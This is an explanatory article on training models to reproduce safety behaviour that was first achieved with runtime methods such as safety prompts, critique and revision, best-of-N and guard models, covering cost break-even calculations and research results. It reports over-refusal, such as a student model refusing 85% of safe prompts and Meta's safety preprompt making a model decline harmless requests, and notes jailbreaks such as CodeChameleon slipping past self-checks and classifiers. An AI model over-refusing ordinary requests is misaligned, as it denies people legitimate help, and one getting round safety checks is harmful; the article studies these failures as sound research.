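# Fine-tuning language models on outputs aligned at inference time

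## What it means to fine-tune on outputs aligned at inference time

Fine-tuning on outputs aligned at inference time is a way of training a language model to behave well. A developer first improves a model's answers with a procedure that runs while the model is answering, such as giving it a long set of instructions or having it criticize its own answers. The developer then trains a model on the improved answers so that it gives similar answers without the procedure. "Inference" means running a finished model, and "aligned" means, roughly, that the answers help the user and don't assist with serious harm.

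Fine-tuning saves computation because the alignment procedure runs once over a set of training prompts, instead of on every query for as long as the model is in service. However, the trained model may learn the style of the improved answers but lose some of what made them safe.

### How a model answers, and where a developer can intervene

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

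$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1, and raising it flattens the probabilities. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. A model therefore defines a distribution over possible answers, which researchers call a policy. This matters for safety because a model that declines a dangerous request nine times in ten still complies one time in ten.

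The scores depend on the network's weights, often billions of numbers set by training, so one way to change the model's answers is to change its weights. In the notation of *Safety Context Injection* (2026), training replaces the weights $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$, which the model then uses for every answer. A runtime method keeps $\theta$ and changes what happens around the model while it answers. The same paper notes that training is expensive to repeat. Training can also lag behind new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers the model was trained to refuse. A developer can edit an instruction much faster than retrain the model.

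*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, sorts runtime methods into prompting, manipulation of the model's internal states, and decoding algorithms, which change how tokens or answers are chosen. In practice a developer is likely to meet these:

- Prompting puts instructions or example conversations in front of the user's text.
- In critique and revision, the model drafts an answer, lists the draft's faults and rewrites it.
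- Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and returns the one that a reward model rates highest, a reward model being a model trained to score answers as a stand-in for human or policy judgement.
- Safety reasoning has the model work through a written policy, step by step, before it answers.
- Guided decoding alters the choice of tokens as the model writes, for instance by substituting tokens that a better-behaved model suggests.
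- Activation steering shifts the network's internal activations in a direction that goes with, say, refusal.
- A guard model, separate from the one that answers, checks prompts or answers and blocks the bad ones.

Inference-time alignment methods differ widely in how much computation they need. Best-of-N with N = 16 generates sixteen answers to deliver one. Iterative refinement and multi-step verification can take 10 to 100 times the computation of ordinary sampling per query, according to *Amortized Latent Steering*. Steering with a precomputed vector adds almost no computation, so there is little to gain by training its effect into the weights. Moving a runtime method into the weights makes most sense when the method needs a lot of computation.

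### The recipe

Almost every version of the idea follows the same four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Run the teacher on them. The teacher is the model together with the runtime method.
3. Filter the teacher's outputs.
4. Train the student on the bare prompts paired with the outputs that survived.

The student is the model being fine-tuned. Distillation is the general term for training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or output probabilities.

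Suppose one of the prompts is "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I give it to make it sleep?" By default, the model might name a sedating antihistamine and a dose. At inference time, the developer instructs the model to consider who might be harmed, then has it critique its draft. In the critique, the model notes that the dog belongs to someone else and that an unsupervised sedative could kill it. It then rewrites the answer to advise against medicating the dog and to suggest talking to the neighbour, keeping a log of the noise and calling the local authority if that fails.

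The developer runs the teacher several times on each prompt, and some results are worse. One opens with "In line with my guidelines", which would make no sense to a user who never saw any guidelines. Another refuses to discuss the dog. The filter, which may be a reward model, a set of rules or a person, discards both. In the last step, the developer pairs the good answer with the neighbour's question exactly as typed, without the instruction, the draft or the critique. Training then adjusts the weights to make each token of the good answer more probable after the bare question.

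*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) describes a version in which one model both generates the outputs and is fine-tuned on them. The model receives instructions and a task, and produces scratch work and a final answer. It then learns, through fine-tuning, to predict the final answer from the task alone.

Nobody writes down a rule about other people's pets. The developer hopes the changes to the weights will also affect how the model handles requests about a rival's racehorse or a toddler who won't nap, even though neither appeared in the prompts. Whether they do has to be tested, and depends on which prompts the developer chose and which outputs passed the filter.

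The teacher can also be a whole system, such as the language model and guard model in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026). If the guard rates the exchange safe, the user gets the language model's answer unaltered. Otherwise, the system intervenes. The student is the same language model with a set of learned vectors, called soft prompts, placed before the user's text. Training adjusts only these vectors. The method needs only unlabelled prompts because the guard supplies the safety judgement. After training, a single pass through one model replaces the two-model system, which matters on a phone.

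### The same thing in symbols

A runtime method maps one distribution over answers to another. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) both model it this way. If $p$ is the original policy and $T$ is the runtime method, the improved policy is $T(p)$.

Best-of-N is a simple example. Suppose the model answers a prompt safely half the time, and the reward model always scores safe answers above unsafe ones. Best-of-four returns an unsafe answer only if all four samples are unsafe, which happens with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. So $p$ assigns (0.5, 0.5) to safe and unsafe answers, and $T(p)$ assigns (0.9375, 0.0625), with no change to the model's weights.

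Training looks for weights $\theta$ that bring the student $p_\theta$ close to $T(p)$ across the training prompts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(T(p)(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

If the developer filters the outputs, the filter counts as part of $T$, since it too changes which answers the student learns from.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions $a$ and $b$ it is $\sum_y a(y)\ln\frac{a(y)}{b(y)}$, in units called nats, and it is zero only when the two agree. Before training the student is just $p$, so in the example the divergence is

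$$0.9375\,\ln\frac{0.9375}{0.5} + 0.0625\,\ln\frac{0.0625}{0.5} \approx 0.589 - 0.130 = 0.459 \text{ nats.}$$

If training brings the student to (0.9, 0.1), the KL divergence falls from 0.459 to about 0.009. The value depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them would raise the starting value to 0.725. Forward KL, which puts the teacher first, penalizes the student for giving little probability to outputs the teacher produces. Reverse KL, which puts the student first, penalizes it for producing outputs the teacher rarely produces.

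This looks as though the developer must know the probabilities under $T(p)$, and for a chain of drafts and critiques nobody can practically compute those. Fortunately samples are enough. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes example answers and raises their probability, by minimising the average of $-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$. When the examples come from $T(p)$, that average estimates a quantity called the cross-entropy, and Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, works through the identity that settles the matter:

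$$H\big(T(p), p_\theta\big) = H\big(T(p)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(T(p)\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

The first term on the right is the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, so lowering the left side by training lowers only the KL. Ordinary SFT on the teacher's text therefore already optimizes the objective above, up to sampling error.

One alternative to SFT is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Critique and revision produces such pairs as a by-product. In the dog example, the rewritten answer is preferred over the draft with the antihistamine.

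Developers also choose whose text to train on. Off-policy training uses answers fixed in advance, such as a stored set of teacher outputs in SFT. On-policy training uses answers the student is currently producing, with some signal about how good they are. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that a student trained on fixed answers practises only in situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it soon reaches situations its training did not cover. On-policy training can address this by having the teacher grade the student's own text token by token. This is straightforward when the teacher is a model with an extra instruction, but awkward when the teacher is a pipeline that produces several drafts.

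### Where distillation comes from

The technique is older than chatbots. Averaging the predictions of several neural networks is usually more accurate than using any one of them, but running them all for every user takes too much computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a single network to reproduce such an average and called the process distillation. They credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with compressing an ensemble of models into one earlier.

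Hinton and colleagues trained the student on "soft targets", the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of just the correct label. Given a photo of a BMW, a classifier assigns a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between them reflects how much more a BMW resembles a garbage truck than a carrot. At ordinary temperature, these small probabilities barely affect training, so they raised the temperature. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 at temperature 1, but 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 at temperature 5.

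In a speech-recognition test, one network classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, and averaging the predictions of ten such networks raised this to 61.1%. A single distilled network of the same size reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the gain with a tenth of the compute needed to run all ten. The safety versions attempt something similar, training a model to reproduce the outputs that a model of the same size gives under a more compute-intensive procedure. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained normally and 74 when trained to match a larger network, which made 67.

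In one experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test set, and got 98.6% of them right after the researchers corrected a single bias term. They tuned that correction on the test set, so the exact figure overstates the method's accuracy. Still, the student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. There is less reason to expect such strong generalisation from safety training on sampled text, because the student sees only the answer the teacher gave, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

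The term "distillation" has come to be used more loosely for language models. Lambert distinguishes the technical sense, matching a teacher's output distribution, from the everyday sense, training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "context distillation" for the form in which the teacher receives an instruction or other context that the student lacks.

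### Three arrangements that share a name

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student start from the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is the runtime method. The teacher $T(p)$ can be better than $p$ even when $p$ is the best model anyone has. Lambert describes developers at the frontier, with no stronger model to learn from, using their own model plus a hint as the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a teacher that already exists. That is right when the teacher is a stronger model, but it needs qualifying for self-distillation.

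Distilling a large model into a small one is a different practice, which AI companies routinely use to sell cheaper versions of their products. The student may then fall short simply because it is small, and a good result may be due more to the teacher's size than to any runtime method. If a study uses a larger teacher and also applies a runtime method, it can't separate the effects of the two.

In the news, "distillation" mostly means copying another company's model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list, but acknowledged that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.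 In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing but an attack when Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models.

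Anthropic claims that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a stake in the legal dispute, but the claim is plausible, because someone copying a model for its coding skill sends coding prompts, and the answers contain few refusals to learn from. A developer distilling its own model for safety instead chooses prompts that elicit the safe behavior.

### What is saved and what is lost

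Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how much computation it saves and how much protection it gives up. The saving is the computation $T$ would use on all future queries, minus the computation used once to generate the data and train on it.

The loss is harder to measure. The usual metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. If 30 of 200 harmful requests succeed, the ASR is 15%. A student that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, but it has not matched a teacher that answers harmless requests. The ASR therefore means little without the rate of over-refusal, which is how often the model declines harmless requests.

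A low KL on the training prompts also doesn't guarantee that the student matches $T(p)$ on every prompt, because the objective is an average over prompts the developer chose. A student could agree with $T(p)$ almost perfectly on 999 prompts in a thousand and fail badly on the last, and the average would hardly change. Someone trying to break the model will search for the prompt that fails, whether or not it resembles the developer's prompts, and can send it as often as they like.

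## When moving the cost into training pays

The saving is much easier to calculate than the loss. Let $a$ be the cost of one answer with the runtime method, $b$ the cost of one ordinary answer, $n$ the number of training prompts and $F$ the cost of the training itself. A developer who keeps the runtime method pays $qa$ to serve $q$ queries. A developer who moves it into the weights pays $na$ to generate the training answers, $F$ to train on them, and then $qb$ to serve the trained model. The two totals are equal at

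$$q^* = \frac{na + F}{a - b}$$

and every query after that saves $a - b$.

### Best-of-16

We measure compute in units of one ordinary answer, so $b = 1$. Suppose the runtime method draws 16 answers and scores each with a reward model, and scoring an answer takes a fifth as much compute as writing it. Then $a = 16 \times 1.2 = 19.2$.

For $F$, *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) uses a common approximation: training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and inference takes 2. Training on an answer therefore costs about three times as much as generating it. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) assumes three passes through the data for ordinary fine-tuning. With 50,000 prompts, $F = 50{,}000 \times 3 \times 3 = 450{,}000$, and

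$$q^* = \frac{50{,}000 \times 19.2 + 450{,}000}{19.2 - 1} = \frac{1{,}410{,}000}{18.2} \approx 77{,}500 \text{ queries.}$$

A service with a million queries a day reaches the break-even point in under two hours, while an internal tool with 200 a day needs more than a year.

Both terms in the numerator grow in proportion to $n$, so on these assumptions the break-even is always about 1.55 times the number of training prompts. A filter that discards half the outputs raises the break-even to about 130,000, because the developer must run the teacher 100,000 times to get 50,000 examples.

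The example probably overstates the relative cost of training, because nobody is waiting for the training data. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows a 40% discount on eligible requests that can wait eight hours. Applying that discount to the training answers lowers the break-even point to about 56,000 queries. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) estimates that inference optimised for speed can cost roughly ten times as much as inference that can wait. If generating the data and training on it both cost a tenth as much per operation as live answers, the developer breaks even after about 7,750 queries.

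Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, reported a break-even point of the same form for a method with no fine-tuning ($F = 0$). They paid $29.50 for 500 demonstrations from an expensive model, then put the relevant ones into a cheaper model's prompt. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the cost per task fell from $0.059 to $0.024, so the demonstrations paid for themselves after 843 tasks.

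### A long system prompt

Now suppose the runtime method is a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's text. Say it has 10,000 tokens, the user's question has 500 and the answer has 300. For the Claude models in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so an ordinary answer costs as much as $500 + 5 \times 300 = 2{,}000$ input tokens. If that is one unit, the system prompt adds five more, so $a = 6$. With $n$ and $F$ as before, the break-even is 150,000 queries.

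Few developers pay full price for a prompt they send thousands of times, however. When a model reads a prompt, its attention layers compute a set of vectors for each token. With prompt caching, the provider stores those vectors and reuses them for any later request that begins with exactly the same text. Cached tokens cost much less, and the saving from training shrinks accordingly:

| Price of cached input, as a share of the normal price | $a$ | Break-even (queries) |
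|---|---|---|
| No caching | 6 | 150,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1,050,000 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 2,050,000 |
| 2.5% | 1.125 | 4,050,000 |

Providers already offer all three discounts. For cached input, Anthropic charges 2.5% of the input price on Claude Fable 5.2, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 10% on most other models, and OpenAI charges 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Across the wider market, Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists rates from under 1% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro to 25% for Grok 4.7, and a few hosts charge more. These are prices for outside customers, so a company that serves its own model would use its own costs in the formula.

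The figures in the table are based on the prompt already being cached for every query. By default, Anthropic keeps a cached prompt for five minutes after its last use and charges 25% extra to store it, so a service with one query an hour pays more with caching than without. A timestamp at the top of the prompt also prevents reuse of the cache, since the text no longer matches. But a service with enough traffic to recover the cost of training quickly also uses the prompt often enough to keep it cached.

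*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of caching on research agents with 10,000-token system prompts. With the best caching strategy for each of four models, the total cost of a session fell by 41 to 80%. The wait for the first token fell by 6 to 31%, well short of the "up to 80%" that *Silent and Costly* (2026) gives for latency.

A fine-tuned model can also cost more per token than the original. OpenAI charges $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, while Sarukkai and colleagues list the ordinary version at $2 and $8. This 50% surcharge makes $b = 1.5$. The prompted model costs the same with cached input at 10%, so $a - b$ is zero and training never pays. This doesn't hold for best-of-16, because most of its cost is in output tokens, which caching doesn't discount.

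### Costs and benefits outside the formula

Whatever the price of a query, training can make responses faster and free space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A developer can draw sixteen samples in parallel, but the user sees nothing until they are complete and the reward model has chosen one. Critique and revision is slower because each stage depends on the one before. A cached system prompt of 10,000 tokens still takes up that much of the context window, but a trained model doesn't need the prompt.

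Training is harder to justify when the policy changes often. After each change, the developer has to generate new data, train again and test again, and must recover the cost before the next revision. With monthly revisions, training in the best-of-16 example is worthwhile only above about 2,600 queries a day.

Retiring a base model has the same effect. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers can use a fine-tuned model only until OpenAI retires its base model. From January 6, 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs. Developers who build on OpenAI's models will therefore soon lose this option, so whether fine-tuning is worthwhile is mainly a question for AI companies and anyone working with downloadable weights.

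The developer also needs to test the new model by attacking it, checking that it still answers harmless questions, and comparing it with the teacher. This testing is added to $F$ in the numerator. Every 100,000 units of testing raises the break-even point by about 5,500 queries for best-of-16 and by 400,000 for the system-prompt example with cached input at 5%.

### How much inference training can replace

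The formula also assumes that the student's answers are as good as the teacher's, which they often aren't. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a method called RandOpt, which selects the best 50 of 5,000 variants of a model and runs all 50 on each question. Distilling the 50 into one model took about 2% as much compute as the original training. On grade-school maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.8% on its own, 76.4% with RandOpt and 74.9% after distillation, so it kept 91% of the gain. The corresponding scores for a 3-billion-parameter model were 79.8%, 87.1% and 84.3%, so it kept 62%.

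*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) calculates the break-even point in energy for replacing a large model with a smaller distilled one. Inference took 0.68 joules per token for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.27 for a 1-billion-parameter model. At those rates, the smaller model would save enough energy to offset an extra 100 kilowatt-hours of training after about 880 million tokens. This assumes that the small model is an acceptable substitute, which it wasn't, since its quality score after distillation was 0.70, against 0.90 for the larger model with ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation avoids this problem because the student is no smaller than the teacher.

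Research on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, supports moving compute from inference into training. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) argues that the extra training compute is spread over every query the model later answers. Its method multiplies training compute and leaves the speed of answering unchanged. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, later checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B needed less inference compute to get a given number of adversarial maths questions right.

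*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimises model size, training data and number of samples together, and finds that repeated sampling favours training a model on far more data than the usual rule recommends. Such models are harder to fine-tune, so the model best suited to repeated sampling may be difficult to distil into later.

In the theoretical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra samples help more than extra training data when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Best-of-N should therefore be a weaker teacher on hard problems, and a student trained only to imitate it can't be expected to do better. None of these studies measured safety, so they are only a rough guide to distilling refusals.

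### On a phone

The case for training is clearest when a device has no room for the runtime method. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, addresses this situation by replacing the guard model with a soft prompt of 100 vectors. Processing the soft prompt takes about as much compute as processing 100 extra tokens.

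In each training step, the language model answers a prompt and the guard estimates the probability $\alpha$ that the answer is safe. The two-model system would return that answer with probability $\alpha$ and a stock refusal with probability $1 - \alpha$. Training adjusts the vectors to raise the student's probabilities for the answer and the refusal towards those values, and stops raising the refusal's probability once it is at least $1 - \alpha$.

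The researchers present this as minimising the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If that distance is 0.05 for some prompt, the student is at most five percentage points more likely than the teacher to give any kind of answer, including an unsafe one. However, training minimises a proxy for an upper bound on the distance. For long answers, the bound stays near 1 even when the student and teacher match perfectly, so completing training doesn't show that the distance is small.

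The researchers trained on 10,000 prompts and tested four models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They compared soft prompts with steering vectors and with LoRA, which trains small matrices inserted into the network's layers. Soft prompts gave the largest safety gain at all seven learning rates they tried, sometimes beating LoRA by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers also trained the soft prompt with other objectives, but ordinary next-token training and reinforcement learning on the guard's verdict helped little.

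The soft prompt added under 1% to memory and 9 to 10% to compute per token, measured with 512 tokens of context. The guard added 30 to 100% to memory, and its compute overhead fell from 114% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. The paper's headline comparison with a system that needs twice the resources therefore holds only for the smaller models.

Besides the overhead, there was a loss of accuracy. On the phone, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school maths fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. Over-refusal also depended heavily on the training objective. On 2,000 safe prompts, the original model refused 27% and the two-model system 36%. The student trained on total variation also refused 36%, while one trained on KL divergence refused 85% despite comparable safety scores.

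The size of the safety gain also depends on which guard model rates the answers. Before any soft prompt was added, Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger relative of the guard used in training, rated about 71% of the smallest model's answers to harmful requests as safe. Granite Guardian, an unrelated guard, rated 92% of them as safe, which left much less room for improvement. With the soft prompt, Granite Guardian rated 98% as safe.

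### Keeping the runtime method for risky queries

The Qualcomm researchers suggest adding light runtime monitoring to the soft prompt. More generally, a developer can let the trained model answer most queries and keep the full runtime method for the ones that look dangerous. Suppose a small classifier costs 0.05 units per query and sends 5% of queries to best-of-16. The average cost is

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 19.2 + 0.05 = 1.96 \text{ units,}$$

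about a tenth of the cost of running best-of-16 on everything. The break-even moves only from 77,500 queries to about 82,000.

That comparison overstates the benefit of training, though, because a developer could put the same classifier in front of the untrained model and also use 1.96 units per query. In a mixed arrangement, the saving comes from the classifier. The reason to train as well is that the model should then give better answers to the risky queries the classifier misses.

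There is some evidence that a small classifier can decide how much checking each query needs. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) had a model pause every 32 tokens to judge whether its text so far was harmful, and back up if it was. They then trained a small network to predict how many checks a query needed from the model's internal representation of the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the attack success rate to 8% and took 4,000 seconds on a batch of harmless summarising tasks, compared with 10% and 4,822 seconds for the best fixed schedule.

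Sarukkai and colleagues instead use disagreement to decide when to call the expensive model. Their cheap model proposes three actions at each step, and the expensive model takes over if they differ. On AppWorld, a set of office-style tasks, the expensive model took over on 22% of steps. This raised the success rate from 55% to 66%, still short of the expensive model's 82%, and nearly doubled the cost, to 29% of that of using the expensive model alone.

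Disagreement among a model's answers is a reasonable sign that it is confused about a task, but a poor sign that a request is dangerous, because a successful jailbreak may well get the same harmful answer three times out of three. A classifier that looks for harmful intent can miss jailbreaks too. Even when Phan and colleagues let the model keep checking itself to the end of every answer, an attack called CodeChameleon still succeeded 60% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A disguised request that gets past the model's own check could plausibly get past a classifier built on the same internal representations, and it would then go to the trained model with no further safeguard.

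## Training on answers written under an instruction that is then removed

A system prompt is the simplest runtime method to train into a model, because the teacher is the same model with extra text in front of the question. This text, called the context, can be a list of rules, a character description, example conversations or a document.

Suppose the context $C$ is "You are a safe and responsible assistant" and a training prompt $x$ is "Help me get into my flatmate's email."

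When $C$ precedes $x$, the model writes an answer $y$ that declines and suggests talking to the flatmate. The developer then deletes $C$ and uses context distillation to train the student to produce $y$ from $x$ alone with about the same probability as the teacher did from $C$ and $x$ together.

### The loss, and how it differs from SFT

Write $p$ for the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and $q$ for the student. The loss is

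$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid C, x)\,\big\|\,q(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In self-distillation, the initial loss is due entirely to $C$. In practice, the software computes the loss one token at a time. It gives both models the same answer so far, but gives only the teacher $C$, and compares their probabilities for the next token.

*RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to make that comparison. One is the cross-entropy on the token the teacher sampled, $-\ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is ordinary SFT. The other is the KL divergence from the teacher's full distribution over next tokens. On average, both change the student in the same direction, but a single example carries much less information under SFT.

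To see why, suppose an answer can only begin with "Sorry" or "Sure". With $C$ in view, the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Without $C$, the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7, so the KL divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.785 - 0.251 = 0.534 \text{ nats.}$$

For a softmax, the push on a word's score equals its target probability minus its current probability. When the student trains on the teacher's full distribution, the push on "Sorry" is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ every time. With SFT, the word sampled from the teacher has a target probability of 1, and every other word has a target of 0. Four times in five the sampled word is "Sorry", and the push on "Sorry" is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. One time in five it is "Sure", and the push on "Sorry" is $0 - 0.3 = -0.3$, which is in the wrong direction. The average is still $0.8 \times 0.7 - 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.5$.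 But if the developer samples only one answer to this question and trains on it repeatedly, the student moves toward giving that word every time, even if the word was "Sure".

Training on the full distribution has drawbacks too. It requires the teacher's probabilities, and Snell and colleagues couldn't distill GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface was too limited. It also passes on the teacher's faults, so a student that matches the teacher perfectly in this example still begins with "Sure" one time in five. If the developer trains on sampled text instead, they can discard the answers that help with the break-in, which may make the student safer than the teacher.

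### The 4,600-word prompt

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic distilled a prompt made up of 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt left about 1,500 tokens of the model's 8,192-token context window for anything else.

Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations themselves would be simpler, but it would make the model more likely to produce text like those conversations, whereas a developer wants it to behave as though they were in its prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list makes a model very confident about counting, but doesn't lead it to predict 64 at the start of a new text.

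In their version of the method, the researchers used existing text instead of having the teacher write answers. They put the prompt in front of this text, half of it general pretraining data and half questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, and recorded the probabilities that the teacher, a 52-billion-parameter model, gave to each next token. Because the vocabulary had about 65,000 tokens, they stored only the 50 most likely at each position and combined the rest into a fifty-first category. They then trained models of every size on these records, so for all but the largest student, the teacher had more parameters as well as the prompt.

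Contractors chatted with pairs of models and picked the more helpful and honest response. They preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which the researchers called weak evidence of a loss from distillation. However, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss, since the same contractors preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to one a quarter of its size only 55% of the time.

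The researchers also had the models continue 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and scored the continuations with an automated detector. In the largest models, prompting and distillation reduced toxicity by similar amounts. It is harder to tell how much either method helped, because the prompted and distilled models were also explicitly asked for a non-toxic continuation and the plain model wasn't.

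### Distilling instructions and examples

Snell and colleagues turned context distillation into a general training method in 2022. The developer writes separate prompt templates for the teacher and the student, so the student's prompt can keep part of the context and omit the rest. They tested this on ten language tasks with an 11-billion-parameter model, scoring answers by their overlap with a reference answer. The model scored 43.4 with the task instructions and 9.0 without them. After distillation it scored 34.7 without them, keeping about three quarters of the gain from the instructions while processing 11.1 times fewer tokens. The starting score was so low because the prompt didn't identify the task without the instructions, so much of the improvement may simply come from learning what kind of answer to give.

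The same method can teach a model what it would otherwise learn from worked examples in its prompt. In a test of translating English questions into database queries, a model with eight examples in its prompt got 28.2% right. After distillation, it got 27.9% right without the examples, whereas direct fine-tuning on the eight examples reached only 18.9%. This fits the counting example, since distillation trains on answers the model writes with the examples in its prompt, and can use as many new questions as the developer generates.

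Snell and colleagues drew 100 samples of each next token from the teacher and used their frequencies instead of comparing full distributions over a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. In the two-word example, 100 draws would give "Sorry" a frequency close to 0.8, which removes most of the noise.

### Safety prompts in Llama 2

Meta used context distillation in the safety training of Llama 2-Chat (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). The developers put a safety "preprompt" in front of adversarial prompts, collected the model's answers, and fine-tuned the model on those answers without the preprompt. They generated the preprompts from templates, filling in adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise". They wanted the model to give reasonable first responses to difficult prompts, which reinforcement learning from human feedback could then improve.

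Annotators had already sorted the adversarial prompts by type of risk, so Meta could also tailor preprompts to the risk. For a request for a guide persuading people that the moon landing was faked, the tailored preprompt identified the category as misinformation and instructed the model to refute the claim, give evidence and point to further reading. Answers written under tailored preprompts scored higher on Meta's safety reward model than those written under generic ones.

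The method also made some answers worse. When Meta applied it to ordinary, helpful prompts, the model refused more harmless requests, so Meta restricted it to adversarial prompts. Even there, if the original answer was good, the preprompt could turn it into a vague statement of concern. Meta therefore scored both answers with the safety reward model and kept the one written under the preprompt only where it scored higher. This kept the large improvements on prompts the model had handled badly and avoided much of the damage elsewhere.

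Such a filter depends on the quality of the reward model. A safety score can reasonably catch answers that became less safe, but it may let through safe answers that became less useful. Touvron and colleagues' evidence for the method also consists of scores from the safety reward model, so it isn't an independent measure of how much safer the distilled model was.

Even after distillation, Meta used a safety prompt in all the evaluations in its technical report and released that prompt as the default, according to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024). After the launch, it deleted the default prompt from its code to make the model more helpful, though this also made it less safe. The published safety results therefore relied on a safety prompt that many users later did not have.

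### What a student can absorb

Models easily learn a style this way. Snell and colleagues had a model complete negative film reviews, with an instruction to end on a positive note. Without the instruction, the average sentiment score of the model's endings rose from 0.24 before distillation to 0.96 after it, slightly above the teacher's 0.94.

A persona seems to transfer too, and it can affect behavior that the context never demonstrates. None of the 14 conversations in Askell and colleagues' prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompt made large models better at choosing the less harmful of two responses. A developer would want a distilled persona to generalize in the same way, but such generalization also makes the persona's effects harder to predict from the prompt.

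A fixed policy for a narrow task can work better when distilled into a model than when given in its prompt. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, tested system prompts for answering medical questions and for classifying harmful posts. On the classification task, Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7% without the prompt, 69.5% with it, and 83.3% after ordinary context distillation. The student beat the prompted teacher in all six combinations of model and task, probably because it was trained on many questions of the same kind as those in the test. These scores are weak evidence about refusals, because recognising a hateful post is also a different skill from declining a harmful request.

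Changing facts with this method is harder. Snell and colleagues distilled prompts that each stated one altered fact, such as a landmark being in a different city, and told the model to leave unrelated facts alone. The share of reworded questions on which the model favoured the new fact rose from 34% to 79%, but its accuracy on neighbouring facts, which should have stayed the same, fell from 80% to 48%. Some of that drop came from the teacher, which scored only 58% on the neighbouring facts with the instruction in its prompt.

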